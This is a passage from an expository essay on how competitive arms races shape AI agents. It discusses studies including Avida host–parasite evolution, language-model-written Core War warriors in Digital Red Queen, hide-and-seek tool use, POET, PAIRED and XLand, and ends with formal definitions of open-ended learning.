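Because of this shape, a program that trains only against the weak rock can win with the weak paper and make no real progress. But if its opponents include all three weak moves, it has to find a strong move to beat them all. Czarnecki and colleagues proved more generally that if a population covers a whole cluster, any strategy that beats all its members must come from a higher cluster. When they simulated training on their nine games, small populations cycled through strategies, while those above a certain size reached the best strategy in almost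 every case. In a game made up only of cycles, no population was large enough to do so.

This would explain why AlphaZero did not need a league. Its tree search makes even a mediocre network play fairly well, so it may have started above the widest part of the top. AlphaStar had no such search, and imitating people probably got it only part of the way there.

### Evidence from human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over a billion records of online chess games between people. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as one strategy, and measured how the groups did against each other. Cycles were most common at ratings of 1,300 to 1,700, where most players are, and became rarer above and below. In simulated training on these results, a population of 50 was enough to avoid cycling.

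The study's method could produce the shape by itself. Where two groups had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the players' ratings to fill in the result, and results filled in this way can't form cycles. Very strong and very weak players are rare, so more of their results were probably filled in, which would make the top and bottom look narrower than they are. Players with the same rating may also have opposite styles, so a group of players doesn't represent a single strategy.

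Li, Xiong and colleagues (*JiangJun*, 2023) found a similar shape in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), but used the same method to fill the gaps. Their experiments with programs are better evidence. They trained an AlphaZero-style program and found versions of it that beat one another in a cycle, so self-play can cycle even in a board game with no hidden information. They then built JiangJun, which combines AlphaZero's tree search with PSRO. It beat the AlphaZero-style program in 85% of games at one point in training, and later won more than 99% of its games against people on WeChat.

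Li and colleagues also trained new opponents to beat each program. These opponents won 25.5% of their games against the AlphaZero-style program but only 8.4% against JiangJun. Training against a varied population had made JiangJun harder to exploit as well as stronger. But these opponents used the standard AlphaZero method, and a specialised attacker like the one that beat KataGo might do better.

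### A ceiling set by the game

If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, an arms race in one fixed game should escalate and then settle. As players near the highest level of skill, they have fewer new styles to prepare for and learn less from a league. The number of situations that call for different answers, N in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, would shrink as play improves. A league would then make its players robust against different opponents, up to the limit of what the game rewards, but give them no reason to learn anything beyond that.

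Play near the top may also be less orderly than the picture suggests. KataGo loses to an attacker that amateurs can beat, and KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle that runs from near the top of Go almost to the bottom. The hypothesis allows for this, because it only requires a higher cluster to beat a lower one when each plays its best mixture. But a player near the top of a game can still lose to a weak opponent with the right trick. In StarCraft, where players hide their plans, even perfect players would probably have to vary their strategy at random.

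Little is known about how far AlphaStar's skill extends beyond its training. Each main agent played a single race, and Vinyals and colleagues didn't test any of them on another task. They didn't test AlphaStar on new maps either, though that would have been only a small change to the game. When the game's publisher replaced some of the maps a few weeks before the matches against people, the researchers had AlphaStar play only on the four that remained instead of retraining it. AlphaStar has no hand-written search, so any planning must happen inside its networks, but the experiments measured results and didn't look for planning.

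## Computer programs that compete: Avida and Core War

A short computer program is much easier to examine than AlphaStar's networks, because researchers can read its instructions and test everything it can do. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) took advantage of this in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. They evolved hosts and parasites in Avida, the software world in which Wagner and colleagues evolved predators and prey.

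### Hosts and parasites in Avida

A host had to perform a logic function to get the resources it needed to copy itself. It could use any of nine functions, but its only logic instruction was NAND, which takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, takes one NAND. AND takes two and OR takes three. The hardest function, EQU, which returns 1 if two bits are the same, takes five. Zaman and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the minimum number of NANDs it needs. The shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely.

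Harder functions brought in no more resources than easy ones. But a parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same functions, and the infection took 80% of the host's processing time. A host could therefore avoid infection by switching to a function that the parasites around it didn't perform.

Hosts and parasites could both perform only NOT at the start. Hosts evolved EQU in 17 of 50 runs with parasites and in none of 50 runs without them. Complexity still rose a little without parasites, because mutations could make a host more complex than its ancestor, and hosts that couldn't perform even NOT or something equally simple died out.

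The difference arose because parasites kept their old functions when they gained new ones. Escalation doesn't explain it, since a complex function protects a host no better than a simple one if the parasites can perform it. If parasites had lost their old functions, the hosts could have switched back and forth between two easy ones, much as Nolfi and Floreano's robots did with their strategies. But suppose that hosts switch from NOT to NAND, and a parasite evolves NAND but keeps NOT. Going back to NOT no longer helps the hosts, so they have to find a new function, such as AND. The easy functions run out first, leaving harder ones. Parasites often ended up with four or five functions, while most hosts had only one.

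Zaman and colleagues call this the parasites' "memory", although it is stored across the population's genes, not in any single parasite. It works like an opponent archive that nobody designed. To test the idea, they removed the variety in both populations by keeping, at each step, only one resistant host and then one parasite that could infect it. These hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

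The researchers also tested hosts against previously evolved parasites that could not adapt to them. In one version the mix of parasites stayed fixed, and in another it changed as it had in an earlier run. Hosts in both versions became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could adapt. The version with the fixed mix is better evidence that adapting opponents add something beyond what a fixed set of strong opponents provides, because its parasites died out in only three runs, compared with 30 in the other version.

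Complexity eventually levelled off in the arms race. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that could already perform EQU, average complexity fell and then settled at about the same level as in the runs that had started with NOT. Programs could also evolve EQU without an arms race. In an earlier Avida study without parasites, researchers rewarded programs with extra processing time for performing harder functions, and 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The parasites had roughly the same effect as a well-designed set of rewards, without anyone having to design one.

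The hosts became more complex without becoming more general. Most could still perform only one function, while the parasites were generalists. A host couldn't switch functions during its own life, but its descendants could switch more easily, because mutations that swap one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These hosts were the kind of quickly changing specialists that Nolfi and Floreano had described.

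### How Core War works

The hosts in Avida had only nine functions, which left little room to improve. Core War, a programming game from 1984, leaves far more room. Players write programs called warriors in a simple language called Redcode, and the warriors fight inside a simulated computer. Its memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors take turns executing one instruction, and the last warrior running wins.

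The memory doesn't separate programs from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions, or its own. The DAT instruction ends any process that executes it. The SPL instruction starts an extra process, and a warrior stays alive until all its processes have ended. Extra processes make a warrior harder to kill but slow it down, because they share its turns.

Some warriors are bombers, which scatter DAT instructions through memory. Replicators copy themselves to many places, and scanners look for the enemy before they strike. Players call these three types stone, paper and scissors, because replicators tend to beat bombers, bombers tend to beat scanners, and scanners tend to beat replicators. The game could therefore easily produce cycling.

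Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, set up an arms race in which a language model wrote the warriors. They scored each battle by how long a warrior survived and how few others survived with it. In a battle of N warriors that lasts T steps, warrior i scores

Σₜ (N/T) · Aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t)

Here Aᵢ(t) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step t and 0 if it isn't. The living warriors share N/T points equally at each step. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. Killing earlier earns a higher score, so a kill a quarter of the way through gives the winner 1.75 and the loser 0.25. Battles lasted up to 80,000 steps, and Kumar and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 battles with random starting positions.

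### The search for new warriors

A search that keeps only the best warrior can easily get stuck, because most small changes to a good Redcode program make it worse. Kumar and colleagues instead used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It sorts solutions by features that the user chooses and keeps the best one of each kind. For warriors, the features were the number of processes they started and the amount of memory they used, which together form a grid. The search repeats these steps:

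1. Pick a warrior at random from the grid.
2. Ask the language model to change it in a way that might improve it.
3. Run the new warrior in battles to get its score and its place in the grid.
4. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the warrior already there.

MAP-Elites keeps the best warrior of each kind, even if warriors of other kinds could beat it. This can help because a mediocre warrior of a rare kind may be one change away from a very good one. When Kumar and colleagues treated all warriors as one kind, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

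The language model, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 mini, supplied the mutations. Its input included a short Redcode manual and the warrior's code, but not the results of the battles. Random changes to Redcode mostly produce programs that don't work, and the model's changes made sense more often. Still, the warriors it wrote on the first attempt beat, on average, only 1.7% of the human-written warriors in the first experiment.

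The arms race began with one warrior. The search found a champion against it, then a second champion against both, and so on. Old champions never changed. This resembles fictitious play, except that each newcomer fights all its predecessors in the same battle. It only needs a high score in this free-for-all to "beat" them, and it may get that score partly because its opponents kill each other.

### Many narrow winners

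Kumar and colleagues first ran one round of search, with 1,000 steps, against each of 294 human-written warriors, producing 294 specialists. Of the human warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one specialist, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors.

As with Nolfi and Floreano's robots, a specialist that beats a given opponent is usually easy to find, even for a search that can't produce a good general player. The 96.3% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the search had mastered Core War.

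### What changed over many rounds

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full arms race 96 times, starting from a different human warrior each time. They tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human warriors and defined a champion's generality as the share of them it beat or tied.

Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the better champions beat 80% of the human warriors and tied with another 4%. This is good evidence of robustness across opponents, because each run trained against only one human warrior, the one it started from. People wrote the test warriors from their own ideas about the game, so these opponents had less in common with the champions than AlphaStar's outside opponents had with its league.

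Generality also rose when new warriors had to beat only the latest champion, which is surprising because that set-up should encourage cycling. One possible reason is that every round began with all the earlier champions in the grid, regardless of the number of opponents. Old skills could survive there as raw material even when they weren't needed to beat the current opponent, somewhat like the old functions that survived in Avida's parasites.

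A longer history of opponents reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted triplets of champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77% fewer of these triplets when new warriors faced up to ten earlier champions instead of one.

But the test doesn't include opponents built specifically to beat the champions, like those that beat KataGo. Human players wrote the 317 warriors without knowing the champions, and Kumar and colleagues don't report evolving specialists against the final ones. For nearly every human warrior, their search found a warrior that could beat or tie it, so it could probably do the same for most of the champions.

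The measure of generality also rewards warriors that are merely hard to kill, because a tie counts as much as a win. The warriors that did best tended to start many processes and use little memory. Like "go higher" in the number game, that strategy may work well against very different enemies without any need to recognise them. If so, a warrior would gain little by searching for a response, even if it faced hundreds of opponents.

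### More general and more alike

As the champions became more general, those from different runs also behaved more alike. Kumar and colleagues compared the champions' scores against each of the human warriors and found that they grew more similar over the rounds. They also converted the text of each program into a list of numbers, and by this measure the code from different runs stayed as varied as before. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a plain-language account from the company behind the study, compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

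As the arms race made the champions more general, their behaviour changed less and less from round to round within each run, which suggests that they were approaching a stable way of playing. A strategy that already works against most opponents needs less change to beat a new one.

Part of this slowdown comes from the rules of the experiment. The second opponent makes up half of the opposition, but the tenth makes up only a tenth, so each new champion changes the task less than the one before. Kumar and colleagues point this out, but it doesn't explain why separate runs became more alike, which they hadn't expected.

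The convergence was also weak. It didn't appear in every run and was detectable only when many runs were combined. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Similar scores don't necessarily mean similar tactics, since a bomber and a replicator that beat the same opponents would count as alike. All the runs also used the same language model, whose biases could have made their results more alike.

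The 96 runs did not change GPT-4.1 mini, so its first attempts at writing warriors would have been as poor afterwards as before. Only the stored programs improved. They can have at most 100 instructions when they enter a battle and are useless outside Core War, so the study couldn't show transfer. It also didn't look for planning inside the warriors.

It was also simpler than the contest in Avida, where both populations kept changing. Each champion adapted to its predecessors, which no longer changed. Sakana AI leaves contests in which many warriors evolve at once to future work.

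### Several language models at once

Warriors written by the same language model may share blind spots, as KataGo and its copies did, if there are kinds of program that the model rarely writes. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) extended Digital Red Queen to teams of four language models, each running its own search. After every round, each search passed its champion to the others, both as an opponent and as a starting point for new warriors.

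They compared a mixed team with four copies of one model and with one model working alone. All three made about the same total number of calls to language models. This was the average peak generality of the champions against a set of human warriors:

| Language model | In the mixed team | In a team of four copies | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
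| GPT-5.2 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 53.8% | 65.0% |

Every model did best in the mixed team, and in two of the four cases a team of four copies of one model did worse than that model alone. But there were few runs, and many of the gaps are no larger than the differences between runs. Sonnet's results in the mixed team varied by about nine percentage points, and the mixed team's lead over the team of Sonnet copies was only 2.5 points.

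The evidence for greater variety is stronger. The mixed team's warriors filled 80.6% of the cells in their combined grid, compared with 63.0% for one model and 59.0% for four copies. Donaghy and Rastogi also report that the mixed team had by far the highest total score over all cells, but the caption of their chart attributes that lead to the teams of copies. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two uses of the shared champions, so the benefit may have come from unfamiliar opponents or from better programs to copy.

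### A set of strategies instead of one

Digital Red Queen looks for one warrior that can handle any opponent. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) looks for a varied set of strategies on both sides of a game. Its method evolves one side against a fixed group of opponents and then swaps the sides. Before each swap, it holds a tournament and groups the candidates by which opponents they do worst against. The best of each group become the next opponents. Simione and Nolfi sorted their robots in much the same way earlier.

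In a game in which a fast but clumsy cat chases a slow but agile mouse, choosing opponents by who had trouble with whom produced a set of cats that together could catch every mouse in the final tournament. No single cat could catch them all, but at least one cat typically caught even the hardest mouse with more than half of the time left. When Anne and colleagues used the original method, which chose opponents by how the matches appeared on screen, some mice typically escaped every cat.

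Like the cats, the specialists in Kumar and colleagues' first experiment were strong as a group but weak individually. If no strategy in a game works against every opponent, a varied set of strategies may be the best an arms race can produce. But to use the set, someone has to recognise the opponent and pick the right member, which would take a more general skill than any of the cats has.

### Language models that see the results

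GPT-4.1 mini suggested changes without knowing how its warriors had fared, but in Yang, Lieret and colleagues' *CodeClash* (2025), language models could read the logs of earlier battles before editing their programs. In one Core War test, the models had to beat a ladder of 264 human-written warriors one at a time. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached rung 260. Much stronger models now exist. But reaching a high rung doesn't establish generality, because a program that beats one warrior may no longer beat those on lower rungs.

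The models often failed to learn from defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those after a loss. Yang and colleagues also compared the programs a model wrote in repeated tournaments against the same opponent in BattleSnake, another of the games. The programs became less alike with every round, so competition doesn't seem to push code towards one standard solution. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding.

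Researchers can also use a language model to find out how much the choice of opponents matters. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), argues that a program that improves itself can't get past the limits of its test. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the test harder as they evolved programs for a three-on-three naval game of capture the flag. Their system added each new champion to the pool of opponents and doubled the weight of the opponent that the champion did worst against.

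A rival system that used the same language model but a fixed set of opponents won 78% of its games against those opponents and only 34% against five unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues' system won 74% and 62%, respectively. Its changing opponents probably explain only part of this result, because the system also tested promising programs in 20 games per opponent instead of three. Removing this extra testing lowered its score more than any other removal did, though each comparison was a single run.

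One of the evolved programs contained a search procedure that simulated the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 directions in which a player could move, then used the results to choose one. None of the four programs that Li and colleagues started with did this, although one already used another kind of search to bring the flag home. The new procedure adapts a method that roboticists published in 1997, so the method was probably in the language model's training data.

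The language model therefore supplied the search procedure, and the contest selected it. Ordinary training has to build such a procedure gradually, but a language model can write a known search algorithm in a single step. That makes internal search much easier to reach, even in a narrow game with a modest number of opponents.

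## Environments that grow harder as the agents improve

Core War's warriors kept meeting new opponents, but the game itself never changed, which limited the abilities they could need to win. That limit might be higher in a world with more things to use, or in one that gets harder as the players improve.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each moment, the hiders scored +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers scored the opposite, and neither team scored for touching a box. The seekers couldn't move at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

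Six strategies emerged in turn:

1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together to make a shelter and locked them.
3. About 75 million games later, the seekers pushed ramps up against the shelter and climbed in.
4. After another 10 million games, the hiders moved the ramps out of the way and locked them before building.
5. After about 380 million games in all, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
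6. The hiders locked every box and ramp before the seekers could move.

The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed some of these strategies. The agents also needed a lot of data. According to OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues worked, agents that learned from smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth strategy within the number of games allowed.

Competition made the agents' behaviour more purposeful. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents without competition, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. Those agents pushed objects around with no apparent purpose, and interacted with them less meaningfully as the number of possible situations grew.

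The contest ended because the seekers had nothing left to try. Once every object is locked, they have nothing to climb on or carry, and the simulator doesn't let them dig a tunnel or break a box. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the game has a bounded set of strategies and would probably not produce more than these six. But it is hard to tell when agents have stopped finding new strategies. About 270 million games passed between the fourth strategy and the fifth, and anyone who stopped training during that time would have concluded that the arms race was over.

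The researchers also tested whether these skills transferred to five new tasks in the same simulator, such as counting objects, locking boxes in the right order and arranging boxes to match a plan. After further training on each task, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five than both the novelty-seeking agents and agents with no earlier training. They had no advantage at building a shelter around an object, although hiders had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI suspects that the agents' skills were too entangled to adapt easily, and expects skills to generalise better when agents have to use them in more varied settings.

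### Terrains that breed

If a contest ends because the agents have exhausted what their environment allows, a program could keep changing the environment. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that competition at one fixed task, such as Go, will never produce a system that can also write poetry, so the task has to change. They tested the idea on a much smaller scale, with a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses.

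POET starts with flat ground and an untrained neural network that controls the walker. It then repeats three steps:

1. It creates new terrains by randomly changing existing ones, for example by widening the gaps or raising the tree stumps. A terrain can have offspring only if its own walker scores at least 200, which usually means reaching the end. POET keeps a new terrain only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it at first, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial, and prefers terrains unlike those it has already seen.
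2. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
3. It tries out walkers from other terrains on each terrain. If one of them does better than the current walker, a copy takes over.

POET keeps up to 20 terrains at a time and drops the oldest to make room for new ones. This is co-evolution but not really an arms race, because a terrain is not rewarded when a walker fails on it.

A walker solves a terrain if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues picked five hard terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best of five attempts on each terrain scored between 13.6 and 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these walkers learned to move forward until they reached a dangerous obstacle and then stand still until time ran out.

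They also tried a preset curriculum, in which a new walker started on flat ground and moved through terrains that were each slightly harder than the last until it reached the target. Walkers often reached targets in the easiest of three groups this way, but fell well short of those in the harder two. In the hardest group, the gaps were at least twice as wide as in a standard version of the task, and the ground was at least 4.5 times as rough.

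These comparisons favour POET somewhat. All the targets were terrains that POET had already solved, and there may be others that direct training could solve and POET would never reach. Walkers taught through the lessons also got only as much training as POET had used on the sequence of terrains that led directly to each target, while POET was also training walkers on many other terrains that might be useful.

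Moving walkers between terrains was essential. One walker learned to cross flat ground on its knees. This worked well enough that small changes to its gait didn't help, and it was still kneeling after 3,000 more rounds of training. But a copy of it on a terrain with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. POET moved the standing walker back to the flat ground, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling one. The two tennis players with weak backhands could improve them in the same way, by spending a season against someone who made them use that stroke.

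In each run, about half of roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker succeeded. When Wang and colleagues turned off these replacements, POET solved none of the hardest group of terrains.

Skills from one terrain therefore helped on others, although all the terrains were made of the same few kinds of obstacle. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a single walker could handle all of them. POET is designed to produce specialists, each trained for its own terrain.

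The difficulty of the terrains can also eventually max out, because gaps and stumps have a maximum size and the walker's body doesn't change. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aims for a process that can produce new challenges indefinitely, given enough computing power.

### Paying a designer for regret

People set POET's score limits, such as 50 and 300. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a program to find the right difficulty by itself. Their main test was a grid where an agent has to find a green square and a designer decides where to put the walls.

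Two simple kinds of designer don't work well. A designer that places walls at random almost never makes anything like a maze. A designer that is rewarded whenever the agent fails soon learns to wall off the green square. The agent then scores zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing. This is the same disengagement that stalled some of the simulated predators and prey.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. Both agents try every maze, and the designer's reward is the difference between their scores:

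Regret = U(second agent) − U(trained agent)

Here U is an agent's score in that maze. Regret normally means the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the second agent's score stands in for it. The designer and the second agent both learn to maximize this regret, while the trained agent learns to minimize it.

An invented example with four mazes shows why this works. A perfect score is 1, and slower solutions score less:

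| Maze | Second agent | Trained agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A few walls | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long, winding maze | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Green square walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded only when the trained agent fails would choose one of the last two mazes, but PAIRED's designer gets the most reward from the maze with a few walls. The second agent scores higher in easier mazes because it finishes sooner, so the designer tends to do best with the easiest maze that the trained agent can't yet solve. Once the trained agent learns to solve that maze, regret falls towards zero and the designer has to build a harder one.

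Dennis and colleagues proved what the trained agent learns if this process reaches an equilibrium. They treat the designer and the second agent as a single player, and assume that the two are jointly making the best possible reply to the trained agent. That leaves two players in a zero-sum game, in which one wants high regret and the other wants low regret. By a standard theorem about such games, the trained agent's strategy π must then be one that minimises

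max [U(σ, m) − U(π, m)]

where the maximum is over every maze m that the designer can build and every strategy σ that the second agent could use. In other words, the agent makes its worst regret as small as possible. If success and failure are far enough apart in score, and some strategy succeeds in every maze where success is possible, the agent will learn a strategy that does so too. Impossible mazes don't affect the result, because nobody can do better than zero in them.

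In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium. The second agent may also share the trained agent's weaknesses. If neither can solve a certain kind of maze, the regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for building it. KataGo and its copies shared a weakness of this kind in handling rings of stones.

The results are encouraging but modest. Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on unfamiliar mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents whose designer was trained to make them fail solved the same two mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random walls solved neither. If the designer counts as the opponent, this is some evidence of robustness across opponents. The task was always to find the green square, so these tests couldn't show transfer to a different kind of task.

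### Does the opponent have to keep learning?

A budget can also stop a designer from setting impossible tasks. In Hill (2025), *Co-Evolving Complexity*, an attacker creates enemy units that advance on four defenders along ten lanes. Stronger units use much more of the attacker's energy, so it can't send an invincible army. The defenders can move sideways, shoot, heal themselves or use a special ability, and they try to survive as long as possible.

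Hill trained both sides together for 500 games, and also trained each side against an opponent that acted at random. He then counted four tactics. The attacker could flank, by sending units down both edges of the board at nearly the same time, or work in tandem, by sending one unit directly behind another. The defenders could spread out over different lanes or focus on one. Games lasted 83 steps on average when both sides had learned, but 216 when only the defenders had and 14 when only the attacker had. Dividing Hill's counts by the length of the games gives a fairer comparison:

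| Uses per 100 steps | Both sides learned | Only this side learned | Neither side learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker: flanking | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Attacker: tandem | 9.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Defenders: spreading | 4.3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Defenders: focusing | 3.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Defenders that faced a random attacker hardly ever used either tactic, although they survived for a long time. The attacker learned something from random defenders, but far less than from defenders that were also improving.

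Hill concludes that one side's progress stalls when the other stops adapting. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the random opponents had never learned anything. It shows that an agent learns little from an incompetent opponent. A better test would train one side against a skilled opponent that no longer changes. Zaman and colleagues' Avida runs with a fixed mix of evolved parasites came closer to this, and their results suggest that an opponent's continued adaptation does help.

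The tactics are also loosely defined, so an attacker that keeps sending units down the same lane for no reason would score highly for tandem attacks. Hill argues that the arms race makes the defenders more robust, because the attacker may return to any tactic they have forgotten how to stop. That is plausible, but he didn't test the defenders against unfamiliar attackers, and Nolfi and Floreano's robots kept losing old skills in a similar situation.

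### A world with many games

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), the goals change as well as the environments, whereas the walkers always had to walk and the maze agents always had to find a green square. The simulated world, XLand, is a set of three-dimensional landscapes with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. Each player has a goal made up of simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow one", and scores a point for every moment its goal is met.

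Such conditions can describe many different games. Hide-and-seek needs only two, because one player's goal is to see the other and the other's goal is not to be seen. Other combinations describe capture the flag, a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, and games in which the players share a goal. About 200 conditions can be combined into more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, which can be played on more than 10¹⁶ landscapes of nine by nine tiles.

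An average score over so many games would be misleading, because an agent could have a high average despite failing completely in some games. Stooke and colleagues divide an agent's score in each game by the best score that any mixture of known agents can achieve. They then sort the results from worst to best and look only at the lower half. An agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every point in that half and better at one or more. By this measure, an agent that gets a tenth of the best score in every game is better than one that plays perfectly in 40% of the games and scores nothing in the others, even though the second agent has a higher average.

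Training on a fixed selection of games didn't work well. Stooke and colleagues' system instead chose games based on how the agents were doing, and kept changing how it chose them. It trained several populations one after another. Each new population learned at first from the one before, and earlier agents stayed on as players to train with, somewhat as in the AlphaStar league.

The researchers tested the final agent on games kept out of training, including 42 designed by hand. It scored above zero in every test game that a human could solve. It also played hide-and-seek and capture the flag well without having practised them. After about half an hour of extra training on a new game, it often improved greatly, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

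This is much better evidence of transfer than the hide-and-seek agents provided, and it supports OpenAI's guess that varied practice makes skills easier to reuse. But a player earns points for every moment its goal happens to be met, so scoring "at least something" is easy. All the games also use the same controls and physics, and objects of only four shapes and three colours. XLand includes cooperative games and games without a real opponent, so the transfer can't be due to competition alone.

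### Learning during a single game

Stooke and colleagues' agent sometimes seems to work out what to do while it is playing. When it doesn't know how to reach its goal, it moves objects around until it recognises that the goal is met, then stops. This trial and error is a simple kind of search, carried out in the game world instead of inside the network. The agent can't see its score while playing, so it has to recognise success from its goal and what it sees.

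The agent's ability to give up one way of meeting its goal and switch to another owes more to its designers. Stooke and colleagues list this among its emergent behaviours, but they built its network to estimate the value of each option separately and turn to the one that looks best, so the agent didn't have to learn to make that comparison.

A later DeepMind agent, AdA, gives stronger evidence of internal learning. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in an expanded version of XLand, where hidden rules determined what happened when objects touched. Each task had different rules, and the agent could try the same task several times. Its network no longer changed after training, but the agent still improved from one attempt to the next on unfamiliar tasks, about as quickly as people did, by remembering earlier attempts.

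AdA illustrates the chain of steps that could turn a narrow service into a general one. Its tasks had too many possible rules for stored responses to cover, and training couldn't adapt the network to each task in time, so a procedure for learning was useful. But AdA trained alone or with a partner, never against an opponent. A program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it, as POET chose terrains. General ability seems to depend on tasks that keep requiring different answers, and opponents are apparently one way to provide such tasks but not a necessary one.

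### What counts as open-ended

Whether such a process could go on forever depends partly on what "open-ended" means. Under a definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, summarised in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026), a process is open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if the observer is less certain about future ones than about current ones, and learnable if studying the products so far helps to predict later ones.

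Both conditions are needed. Static on an untuned television is always novel, but watching it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next. A ticking clock is learnable but soon stops being novel. Ann and Ben's games both fail as the clock does, because an observer who notices that each player adds one, or that the moves go round in a circle, can predict everything that follows.

Zhu and Van Roy object that a system can keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their own definition measures how much a system needs to know to do as well as it does. For an average reward ρ, this amount is

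B(ρ) = min I(θ; A)

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the system's choice of action, and I is the information, in bits, that the choice carries about those facts. The minimum is over all ways of choosing that earn at least ρ on average. If one of eight slot machines pays out and the others don't, always choosing the right one takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one machine in eight. An environment is open-ended if some system can keep improving so that B, averaged over the time so far, grows in proportion to that time.

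By this standard, no environment with a finite number of actions is open-ended. With eight machines, B can't exceed three bits, however long the game lasts. Even infinitely many machines aren't enough if their payouts are unrelated, because B then grows only with the logarithm of time.

Zhu and Van Roy also describe an environment that is open-ended. It has an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed hidden amount to the reward when it is on. Most of the amounts are negative, but about 16% are positive. A system can turn on any finite number of switches, and there are always more good ones to find. A system that considers only the first 100 switches eventually has nothing left to learn, while one that gradually considers more can improve forever. The environment remains open-ended even if the reward can never exceed 1, since a system can keep getting closer to 1 by learning more.

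The two definitions have different consequences for a bounded task such as fraud detection. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the task could be open-ended if thieves keep inventing tricks that a bank's analysts can't predict but can learn from. This wouldn't make the detector more general, because it could handle each new trick with a special rule and lose the old rule.

Zhu and Van Roy's definition is harder to satisfy. A detector with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, which limits how much information it can use. The network that controlled Nolfi and Floreano's prey had 22 adjustable parameters of eight bits each, so choosing the best settings against a fixed set of predators takes at most 176 bits of information. For a network with billions of parameters, the limit is too high to matter much in practice.

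A more practical obstacle is that information expires. Suppose a detector needs ten bits to recognise this week's trick, and thieves drop the trick a week later. The detector has to learn something useful every week, but it never needs more than ten bits at once. These Red Queen dynamics wouldn't count as open-ended under Zhu and Van Roy's definition, which requires an ever larger stock of knowledge that stays useful. The detector would need such a stock if, for example, old tricks kept coming back along with new ones. Strictly, the definition doesn't yet apply to arms races, because it covers only environments whose hidden facts stay the same. Zhu and Van Roy name changing environments as an important next step.

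Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, ask instead for a small set of basic operations that a system can recombine to solve new problems in very different worlds. They argue that systems like POET and XLand mostly reuse whole skills in situations similar to those where they learned them. A bounded task could meet their standard only if it taught operations that also work elsewhere. The hiders' skill at building shelters did not carry over to other tasks, even within the same simulator.

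## Language models trained on simple competitive games

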